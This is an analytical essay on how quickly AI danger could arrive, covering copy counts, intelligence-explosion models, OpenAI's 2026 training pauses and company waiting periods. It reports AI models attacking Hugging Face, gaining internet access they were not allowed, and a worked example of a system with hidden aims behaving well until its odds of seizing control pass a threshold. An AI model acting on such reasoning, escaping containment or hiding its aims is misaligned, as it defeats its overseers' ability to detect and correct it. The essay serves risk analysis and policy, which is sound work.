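The estimate counts only the computing that the copies use to write, although agents also use much of their computing to read, and it ignores the extra work of handling long texts. It also assumes that the computers run as efficiently when they generate text as when they train. They often don't, because the processors have to wait for data from memory, and at a quarter of the efficiency the number of copies falls to 29,000. The company would also have to take these computers away from its customers and from the training of its next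 model. The 15 trillion tokens and 90 days are illustrative, and a company that trained on twice as many tokens in the same time would need computers that could run twice as many copies. None of these corrections is likely to reduce a workforce of tens of thousands to a few dozen.

Once an AI system reaches a dangerous level of skill, its developer could soon run many copies of it. There might be no AI on Monday that can do the work of a first-rate hacker, and tens of thousands by Friday. If the copies do AI research, they may also help develop the next model sooner.

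A hundred thousand copies are still worth much less than a hundred thousand different experts. If one copy can't do a task, the next usually can't either, given the unanimity that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data. Copies help most with work that divides into many separate pieces, such as searching a million programs for flaws, and least with work that depends on a single hard idea. Many kinds of work also have to wait for something slower than thought, such as a laboratory experiment or a customer's signature.

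The developer also chooses the size of the jump, at least while it controls the weights. A company can run 100 copies for a month, look at what they did, and then run 1,000. Waiting means giving up a month of income or research, which matters more when a competitor is only a few weeks behind.

### Good behaviour while waiting for a chance

A system's conduct could also change suddenly without a sudden change in its abilities. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system with hidden aims has reason to behave well for as long as it can't win. Suppose that, by the standard of its hidden aim, a system values taking control at 100, getting caught and retrained at 0, and continuing to work obediently at 60. Trying to take control is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 60%. If that chance starts at 30% and rises by five points a month, the system behaves perfectly for six months and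 tries to take control in the seventh. Its developers would see no warning in its conduct before then, even though its abilities had been growing steadily.

The chance of success also depends on the system's circumstances. An engineer who gives an agent access to new servers, or switches off a monitor to run a test, might raise the agent's chance from 50% to 70% in an afternoon, even though the model is the same one that passed every test the week before.

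The figure of 60 is open to question, because a system has reason to be patient only if it has something to wait for, and companies replace their models every few months. If a system expects its successor to have different aims, obedience might be worth only 10 to it, and it would gain by acting on any chance of success better than one in ten. Most attempts at such odds would fail, and people could see the failures. Patience makes more sense for a system that expects its successors to share its aims, as Agent-4 can in *AI 2027*.

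Critics of the argument also doubt that any real system could calculate this accurately. It would have to judge its own chances correctly, recognise every test and never slip, and systems with the wrong aims but imperfect judgement would give themselves away first. If each of 116,000 copies had a one-in-100,000 chance of misjudging when to act, and they erred independently, there would be a 69% chance that at least one revealed itself. But copies of a single model share the same judgement, so they probably wouldn't err independently and might all wait or all act together. The objection applies better to the whole series of models from different companies. Some of those would presumably acquire unwanted aims before they could hide them, as the continuity hypothesis predicts.

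Developers would have to notice those clumsy early attempts, which OpenAI was slow to do in July, and respond by removing the aim behind them. Christiano says penalties sometimes only teach a model to cheat more cleverly. If that happened, a company that trained away each visible attempt might be left with a system that still had the aim and had learned to wait before acting on it.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not at all patient. Their behavior is decent evidence that the models of mid-2026 were not hiding until they could win, but it is weak evidence about later models.

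### Which observations would favour steps

Several measurements could help show whether change is coming in steps or gradually before the answer becomes obvious, and the cybersecurity trend is the closest to doing so. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend, and AISI said it was too early to tell whether they were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. The jump was a step if later models return to the old pace from the new, higher level, and an acceleration if they continue at a faster pace, which would be at least as worrying but easier to plan for. AISI needs longer tasks to find out, because its current ones are nearly too easy to measure further progress.

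Partial scores on new simulations would help too, particularly on those with active defenders that AISI is building. If successive models complete 5 steps, then 12, then 20, people will have warning before a model first completes the whole attack. If a model completes an attack when earlier models never got past the opening steps, that would be strong evidence that danger can arrive without warning. Developers could make the comparison fairer by recording, before they train a model, the scores they expect it to get on dangerous tasks. Some forecasts will be wrong, but if the errors are large and the forecasts are nearly always too low, extrapolation from smaller models isn't working.

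A company could also test last year's model with this year's harness and a much larger budget. If the model did much better, it was more capable than its earlier tests had shown, and the company should leave a wider safety margin for the new model. The company could also increase the number of copies it runs in stages and check whether the harm or the useful work grows in proportion. If ten times as many agents caused ten times as many minor incidents, the change would be gradual, but it would be sudden if they began to organise and do things no smaller group had attempted.

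Hidden aims are the hardest case. If weak models made scattered, feeble attempts at sabotage that slowly became more competent over several generations, that would favour the view that danger grows gradually. If danger arrived suddenly, researchers would see no attempts and then a serious one, and by then the observation would be of little use. To find the aim before the model acted on it, they would need to test the model in situations where it believes it could succeed, or examine its internal workings. However, models can often recognise such tests, and according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it is still unclear which sudden changes in a model's behaviour reflect real changes in its internal mechanisms.

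## Whether AI doing AI research could outrun human response

A company that can run tens of thousands of copies of a model can use them to develop the model's successor. If the successor is a better researcher, its copies will finish the next model sooner, while the people who must notice and respond to trouble still work at human speed. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once machines could design better machines than people can, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Economists who have since modelled the process are less sure, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before.

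In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published in 2025 by the research institute Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered AI systems that could handle all of AI development, from framing a question to training the new model. They argued that the feedback from AI improving AI could overcome diminishing returns.

In September 2026, more than 20 researchers took their argument about automated AI research to governments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) claims that AI is on track to do most AI research within a few years, and that years of progress might then take months or less. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Pachocki and Clark signed in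 a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

### When the loop speeds up

Both papers focus on software, meaning training methods, data and code. An improved model can be used for research almost at once, whereas better chips need factories that take years to build. Software efficiency is how much AI work a given set of computers can do. If it doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality.

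Whether progress speeds up depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Doubling the total research quadruples efficiency if *r* is 2, but raises it by only about 40% if *r* is 0.5.

Take the simplest case, in which AI does all the research, the number of computers stays the same and researchers lose nothing by working in parallel. Each doubling of efficiency then needs 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much research as the one before. But the AI workforce has also doubled in the meantime, so the time each doubling takes changes by a factor of

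2<sup>1/*r*</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>.

With an *r* of 2, the next doubling needs 1.41 times as much research, but twice as many researchers are doing it, so it takes 0.71 times as long. With an *r* of 0.7, it takes 1.35 times as long, and progress slows even though AI does all the work. The table starts from an assumed first doubling time of four months.

| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Five doublings (32-fold) | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
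|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 40 months | 214 months |
| 1 | 1 | 20 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 16 months | 25 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 11 months | 13 months |

When *r* is 2, the doubling times add up to less than 14 months, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, the formula implies that efficiency would become infinite within that time. This is impossible, so the formula must stop applying before that point, but it could still describe the months in which people have to act.

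If software progress accelerates, a regulator has less time to respond even if it works as fast as before. Suppose it needs six months to investigate a danger and enforce an order. If it begins on the first day, software will be less than four times as efficient when the order takes effect. If it begins after the second doubling, nearly seven months in, software will become about 64 times as efficient during its six months of work.

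### What could slow it down

Research needs experiments as well as researchers, and experiments need computers. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and other preliminary work, and 10% on final training runs. Suppose research output depends equally on AI researchers and on experiments, so that doubling the researchers alone raises it by 41%. Even with an *r* of 2, the next doubling needs 41% more research, which is exactly what the last doubling added. Each doubling therefore takes as long as the one before, and the acceleration disappears.

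Better software might restore the acceleration by reducing the computing power each experiment needs, if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. This wouldn't work if an experiment had to be, say, a hundredth of the size of the final training run to be worth doing, because companies would use the efficiency gains to make both larger. The same computers could still run only a hundred experiments in the time of one full run. Chan and colleagues report that if experiments must grow in this way, a software explosion looks impossible based on the limited data available. They don't know whether experiments must grow, since researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models.

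AI may also be good at only part of the work. Suppose training a model takes 100 days, with 60 spent on a process that AI can improve and 40 on one that it can't. However good the AI gets, training will still take at least 40 days, so it can become at most 2.5 times as fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of temporary speedup a growth spurt, which would end unless AI learned to improve the other process too.

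Each round of the loop also takes time, and a large training run can last three months or more. Ord (2026) proves in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a mathematical model of the loop can reach infinity in a finite time only if the length of its rounds shrinks toward zero, which he thinks is highly unlikely in reality. But rounds of a fixed length still allow extremely fast growth, because each can bring a larger improvement than the last. If every round took three months and four successive rounds multiplied software efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and 16, software would be 1,024 times as efficient after a year.

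People would have seen only three models between the first and the last. Kapoor and Narayanan expect small failures to give warning of large ones, but that can happen only if systems of intermediate power exist for long enough to fail. Ord warns that larger jumps between models would take away this chance to learn. Long training runs therefore don't guarantee that danger will approach slowly and visibly. They do leave a pause between models, which some proposals for a waiting period would extend.

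Finally, *r* must fall below 1 at some point, because a given amount of hardware can do only so much. Nobody knows how far away that limit is, and it matters as much as *r* does. When *r* is 2, the first five doublings take 11 months and the next five take two, whereas each set would take 20 months at a steady pace. If software could improve only 32-fold, which is five doublings, the explosion would bring progress forward by nine months and then stop.

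### What the estimates of *r* are worth

Chan and colleagues rely mainly on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, all high enough for progress to accelerate. But the 90% intervals are wide. They run from 0.73 to 2.09 in one subfield, 0.38 to 2.71 in another and 1.07 to 3.21 in the third. Two of the three include values at which progress would slow down.

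Chan and colleagues use the average of these estimates to calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if nothing else held it back. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The calculation assumes that twice as many researchers would make discoveries 2.6 times as fast, which is what the historical estimates imply on average. But economists usually assume that doubling the researchers less than doubles the rate, because they duplicate one another's work. If doubling the researchers exactly doubled the rate and *r* stayed at about 1.4, the tenfold acceleration would take 23 months instead of 17. Duplicated work would delay it further.

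A deeper problem with the historical data is that AI companies were rapidly buying more computers during the same years, and some software improvements only work at large scale. Some of the gains attributed to researchers may therefore have come from hardware, which would make the estimates of *r* too high. The estimates also mostly leave out improvements made after pre-training, which would make *r* too low. And Ho and Whitfill had to measure research effort by counting the people who published papers in each subfield, which is an imperfect proxy for labour.

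The research workforce would grow far more than it ever has. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In tests on AI research tasks, agents produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's computers could do the daily work of 20 million researchers, if the models were as good as experts and cost no more to run than today's. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way. By the same measure, the last section's example of 116,000 copies comes to about a million researchers, since each copy writes 50 tokens a second all day and night.

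A few thousand people now do this research at the leading companies. Replacing them with millions of AI researchers should shorten even the first doubling, and the year-and-a-half estimate does not account for that. But economists have tested these models of research on growth rates of a few percent a year, so the models are a weak guide to the effect of adding millions of researchers.

### Why the time for action might close

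Chan and colleagues are more confident that AI will do most AI research than that an explosion will follow. They call the evidence for an explosion preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect. They conclude only that there is a coherent way it could happen, and they give no probability. Eth and Davidson co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent check on their argument, but it shows that researchers inside the leading companies take the possibility seriously.

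They expect an explosion to be too fast for ordinary policymaking, since legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up. Some defences would also fall behind because they depend on physical work. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make a vaccine and inject it into one patient at a time. In hacking, by contrast, AI might speed up both attack and defence without such physical delays.

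As people did less of the research, they would also have fewer chances to notice problems and less expertise to fix them. A misaligned system could corrupt the models that came after it. A company or state might turn a modest lead into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack before that happened. According to the paper, "the window for action may close" once an explosion begins.

That describes a legislature's position better than a developer's. A developer could stop its own research agents within hours if it had noticed the danger and still controlled the computers. A legislature might have no time to act after the first clear sign, so it would need to have passed its rules beforehand. The legislature could therefore pass its point of no return on the first day of an intelligence explosion, and the developer months later.

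AI progress could also be slower than the authors fear. They acknowledge that AI might become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it did at everything else, giving people more time to adapt in other fields. Even a general superintelligence would have to wait for laboratory experiments and supply chains. AI might also speed up safety research.

### How much of the research AI does now

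Anthropic has published the most direct measure of automation. It reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning Claude completes the work with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to Chan and colleagues. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings, so this estimate needs an outside check.

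Even if the figure is right, AI could lead a large share of the work and speed up research only modestly. If AI's 26% of the work took no human time, and staff spent the time saved on the other 74%, the company would do 1.35 times as much research (1 / 0.74). AI would have to lead half the work to double the pace, and 90% to make it ten times as fast. Most of the acceleration would come as AI's share neared 100%, so a company could automate much of its research before outsiders saw much change. This calculation leaves out any useful work AI does that nobody would otherwise have done.

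OpenAI similarly reported in September 2026 that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the 22-author paper. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls this an automated research intern, which does well-defined tasks while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

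In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents outside the AI companies by giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. The cases show that agents can do the practical work of a research project and still not produce acceptable research. However, two cases can't show how often agents fail, and the original authors are demanding judges of their own subject.

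Agents have done better on other research tasks. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that came up with an idea, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, where standards can be lower than at a main conference. AI systems have also beaten human experts on an AI safety research problem. But GPT-6 Astra fails some of OpenAI's own debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

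AI agents' remaining weaknesses in research may not last. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in a project. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the previous year's models. If judgement is the main thing agents lack, this trend is a better guide to when AI might do AI research without people than the amount of code agents write.

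### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues, economists and researchers from METR and several universities, tried to calculate whether progress would now keep speeding up even if a company added no more staff or computers. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It differs from full automation because a fully automated laboratory could still run into diminishing returns and slow down.

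Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. On past data, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so each doubling of effort has come with about one doubling of efficiency (an *r* of about 1). The loop would therefore sustain itself if a gain of 4.5 points roughly doubled research effort. They put the threshold at 15% more effort for each point.

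When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI on engineering tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold. To reach the threshold, they would have had to become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high.

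They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger. Reasonable changes to the assumptions can change the result substantially in either direction. Only the first row of the table is their own calculation.

| Assumption | Gain in research effort per point | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' figures | 9% | 15% |
| Human labour makes up a third of research effort | 3% | 15% |
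| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 19% | 15% |
| Software efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold | 9% | 7% |

The second row matters because engineers who work four times as fast still have to wait for experiments. About a third of the cost of developing earlier models went to researchers' pay. The third row reflects that coding agents have improved most in the past year. The tenfold figure in the last row is a published estimate that the paper lists but doesn't use. The fourfold gain is probably an exaggeration, so the loop most likely still falls short in September 2026, but by too small a margin to justify much confidence about 2027.

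Public measures of progress fit that answer. The best score on Epoch's index was still close to its longer-term trend in September 2026. But the private Anthropic data that Christiano cited in November suggested that the pace had roughly doubled. Both could be right, because the public index covers models only after companies have finished and tested them. Even a real doubling would not show that the loop sustains itself, since companies were also hiring people and buying computers.

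An acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to improve quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, than at tasks that need long experience of the world. This might do little for the economy at first, but it could still be dangerous. Hacking may be among the skills that improve, because an agent can check for itself whether an attack on a computer has worked.

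### A measurement that could settle it

The clearest evidence would be software efficiency doubling in less and less time while a company's staff and computers stayed the same. Leading companies are unlikely to stop growing for a year to test this. A company could instead run a smaller experiment, randomly assigning research teams either its newest model or an older one and giving every team the same amount of computing. After three months, it would compare how much each team had improved training efficiency.

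If the two models were one index point apart, the company would need to detect a difference of about 15% in research output. If luck and talent typically make a team's result 30% better or worse than average, the company would need about 63 teams in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. With models five points apart, it would be looking for a doubling of output, which it could detect with a handful of teams. At the recent pace, the best models gain five points in about four months.

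Cunningham and colleagues also suggest cheaper ways to gather evidence. Companies could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling the researchers would add little, computing power is the bottleneck, and millions of AI researchers would add less than their number suggests. Companies could also publish how fast their software efficiency is growing, what share of their technical advances comes from AI, and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. There are no public data on what companies spend on running AI researchers, although OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

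Only the companies that build frontier models have the data and the computers for the full experiment. METR or a government body such as AISI could design it and check the results, but either would need access to the company's research teams. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report standard measures and placing independent auditors inside the companies. Some companies already track such measures voluntarily, but their reports are incomplete and hard to compare.

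Waiting for the acceleration to show in the results would be risky. With an *r* of 2 and a first doubling of four months, the first three doublings take nearly nine months, and the whole series ends less than five months later. A government with a detection time, *d*, of nine months would have little time left to decide what to do. A company could run the experiment with its research teams now, while people still do most of the work.

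## The decision to continue training or to use a new model inside the company

For most of the history of machine learning, a training run was one of the easiest steps in AI development to reverse. Pre-training changes only the model's weights. The developer regularly saves a copy of them, can stop at any of these points, and can delete the files if it dislikes what it finds, losing only the cost of the run. By this reasoning, a company could leave its safety tests until just before release, the first step it couldn't reverse.

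The reasoning fails once a model uses tools during reinforcement learning. To learn to repair software or find security flaws, the model has to run programs on real computers, and it makes many attempts before anyone evaluates the finished model. If one attempt reaches someone else's computer, deleting the weights does not undo its effects there. The July attack on Hugging Face came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so no test before release would have caught it.

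Using a new model inside the company creates a similar risk. Employees may give it access to source code, company computers and the work on its successor. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training. Staff may therefore use a less safe version than customers will get, and use it on more sensitive systems.

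But using a model internally also reveals faults. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work for long periods. The model failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests and a monitor that follows whole sessions. Without this stage, the same failures would have first appeared when customers used the model. This is a good reason for limited internal use, though only a weak reason to give a new model wide access on its first day.

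### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped part of its training twice in 2026. It explained the first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules.

Right after the attack, OpenAI halted work in its research clusters in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It later stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer. Before starting that run, OpenAI wanted to train and test on a smaller scale, check its safeguards and gather more evidence that the model was aligned.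 It gave no score or other standard for how much evidence would be enough. The run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

Other research and work on customer products continued throughout the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The new monitoring is a lasting expense, adding about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

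OpenAI also adopted a standing order like the one that would have saved the electricity company in the first section. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity. If the activity appears to breach a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. For behaviour that the monitors recognise, but only for that, the order could cut *d* + *e* to about an hour, compared with the week that detection alone reportedly took in July.

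The second pause began on 20 September, after an internal research model gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October and published its account on 23 October. Some news reports, such as NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, date the incident to 2 September. But The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying that training resumed 11 days after the pause began, which fits a start date of 20 September.

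OpenAI had said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. To test them, it had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research environments. The agents found weaknesses, which OpenAI says it fixed. It also barred internet access for frontier training and improved its systems for monitoring models and shutting them down. These steps make it harder for a model to get out, but they don't show that the model has become less inclined to try.

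OpenAI also decided for itself that the condition had been met. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a separate pilot review. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

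### Two essays on one day

On 30 November, the heads of the two leading AI companies proposed limits on the AI they build. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued in September that AI capabilities should advance more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he added commitments by Anthropic and an outline for legislation. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

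The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this waiting period an experiment and said it could grow over time.

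He asked Congress to make every frontier company wait longer, 60 to 90 days at first, and to let an agency extend the wait. He also wants the government to be able to halt the training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, under a set procedure that would prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. A power over releases alone would not have covered the model that attacked Hugging Face.

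The waiting period would slow the feedback loop but not stop it, because the previous model can continue the research. Suppose the next model needs 90 days of research by the new one, and the new one works three times as fast as the old one. During a 14-day wait, the old model does what the new one could have done in about five days, so the next model arrives about nine days late. A 60-day wait would delay it by 40 days. If the new model were only 20% faster than the old one, those delays would shrink to about two days and ten days. The rule therefore delays a company little when progress is slow and much more when a new model is a large improvement, which is when people most need the time.

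Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland gave median estimates of the effects of the two waiting periods in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The estimates are highly uncertain, and he assumed that companies would keep to both waiting periods for as long as progress is rapid.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
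|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures for the longer period are also based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei proposed the rule only for models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

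In Lifland's model, the six-week delay in pre-training pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. But Anthropic delayed the run mainly to protect the weights and improve alignment. If the extra security prevented a theft, the delay would be worth far more than those two or three days.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about the 14-day wait. He supposes that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six such waits add up to 84 days, but the real delay would be shorter because older models would keep working. He wants companies to stop altogether.

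Outsiders also struggle to confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that Anthropic decides when its security and alignment are good enough. A reader of the forum LessWrong asked whether the company had simply finished a round of pre-training and would use its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. The best evidence that the delay was real is that Anthropic had already disclosed it on 26 October in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement can have legal consequences. But a prospectus can't show whether the company gave up much by delaying.

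Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a different kind of limit in *People must remain in control of the future*, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even if alignment succeeds, people might be unable to control a well-meaning system far beyond their understanding. Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and people's own abilities grew, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

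Under Altman and Brockman's plan, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before taking a model past each threshold in a series. For the first threshold, the main requirement would be that people can still monitor the model. Altman and Brockman suggest defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model's average uncertainty about the next token is the same as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower perplexity means better prediction.

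Perplexity is attractive for this purpose because it is easy to measure and tends to improve smoothly. But reinforcement learning or a better harness can make an agent much better at hacking without improving its perplexity. Altman and Brockman would use other evaluations alongside it for this sort of reason, and the decision would have to depend mostly on those. Business Standard points out that there is no agreement on how far a system may exceed human abilities before restrictions apply.

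A ceiling on capability would also be hard to enforce, because someone would have to watch every developer able to exceed it. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping its creation would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. Altman and Brockman now say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every frontier company should be willing to make the same commitment.

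### Why companies fear waiting alone

Two companies can both want a delay and still go ahead. Suppose A and B are each about to train a new model, and either could first spend three months on safety work. If there is no catastrophe and they stay level, the future is worth 70 points to each. If one gets ahead, it gets 80 and the other gets 30. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing. The chance of one is 10% if both delay, 25% if only one does, and 30% if neither does. Multiplying each value by the chance of avoiding catastrophe gives these results:

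| | B delays | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | A 63, B 63 | A 22.5, B 60 |
| **A continues** | A 60, B 22.5 | A 49, B 49 |

A and B both do best if they both delay. But if A delays and B doesn't, A gets 22.5 instead of the 49 it would get by continuing. A should therefore delay only if it is about 90% sure that B will too. B is in the same position, so both may continue out of mistrust and get 49 each.

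In this case, trustworthy information could solve the problem. If inspectors in both companies confirmed that each had stopped, neither would have a reason to restart. But if getting ahead were worth 90 points instead of 80, a company that continued while the other waited would get 67.5 points, more than the 63 from a joint delay. Each would then break the agreement even if it were certain the other would keep it. They would need a regulator able to impose a penalty worth more than 4.5 points.

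Anthropic's policy on pauses shows the same pressure. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, used to include a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company removed that pledge in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

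In the example, A would lose a lot by keeping its old promise to delay if B continued, so Anthropic's change is easy to understand. But a believable promise to delay also removes B's uncertainty. If getting ahead is worth 80 points, B would delay too, and A would lose something by withdrawing the promise. If it is worth 90, B would take advantage of the promise and continue. Whether Anthropic's decision was wise therefore depends on how its competitors would have responded to a pause, which nobody outside those companies knows.

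The companies have since shown they will sometimes pause alone for a few weeks. On 14 August, Anthropic said its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI announced its first pause four days later anyway. By the end of the month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had also paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning.

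These sacrifices were small compared with those a long pause would require. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it, and a six-month delay would put the leader well behind. OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost", and complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards.

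A company may also keep going because it trusts itself more than it trusts its competitors. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), gives the example of a developer that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it leads and 60% if another company does. That developer would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. Every company can believe this about itself, but at most one can be right.

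Agreement between companies also raises legal problems. Amodei wrote in September that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A law that applied to every American company would address that, but it wouldn't cover Chinese companies. Amodei says Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones, and seems to think careful choices in the United States could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks developers need many years to learn how to align superintelligence, which would require a deal with China.

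### What should permit a run to continue

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. For a training run, the developer might argue that the model is too weak to do serious harm, that it can't escape its environment, that monitors would catch it in time, or that it isn't inclined to cause harm. The first argument is enough for a weak model, but once a model is capable of serious harm, the developer has to rely on the others.

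Tests alone will rarely be enough to justify continuing to train a model or using it inside the company. If a model never tries to escape in 30,000 test episodes, its developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 10,000. At that rate, a training run of ten million episodes could still contain up to a thousand expected attempts. To be equally confident of fewer than one expected attempt, the developer would need about 30 million clean episodes, and even those would be weak evidence if the model could tell that it was being tested. The case for going ahead therefore has to rest largely on containment and monitoring.

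A developer has to argue that training is safe before the trained model exists, using evidence from smaller or earlier models. Because abilities can increase suddenly during training, permission for a whole run would be too broad. The developer could instead get permission for a set amount of training, test the saved model, and apply again to continue. Permission to use the model for AI research could be a separate decision, because a model that is safe to train in isolation may not be safe to use in developing its successor.

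A company under pressure to continue training or use a new model is a poor judge of its own evidence for doing so. Amodei proposes having outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees. They would examine training as well as finished models, and check whether staff follow the procedures the company describes. The weaknesses METR and Redwood found at OpenAI are a good reason to have such evaluators.

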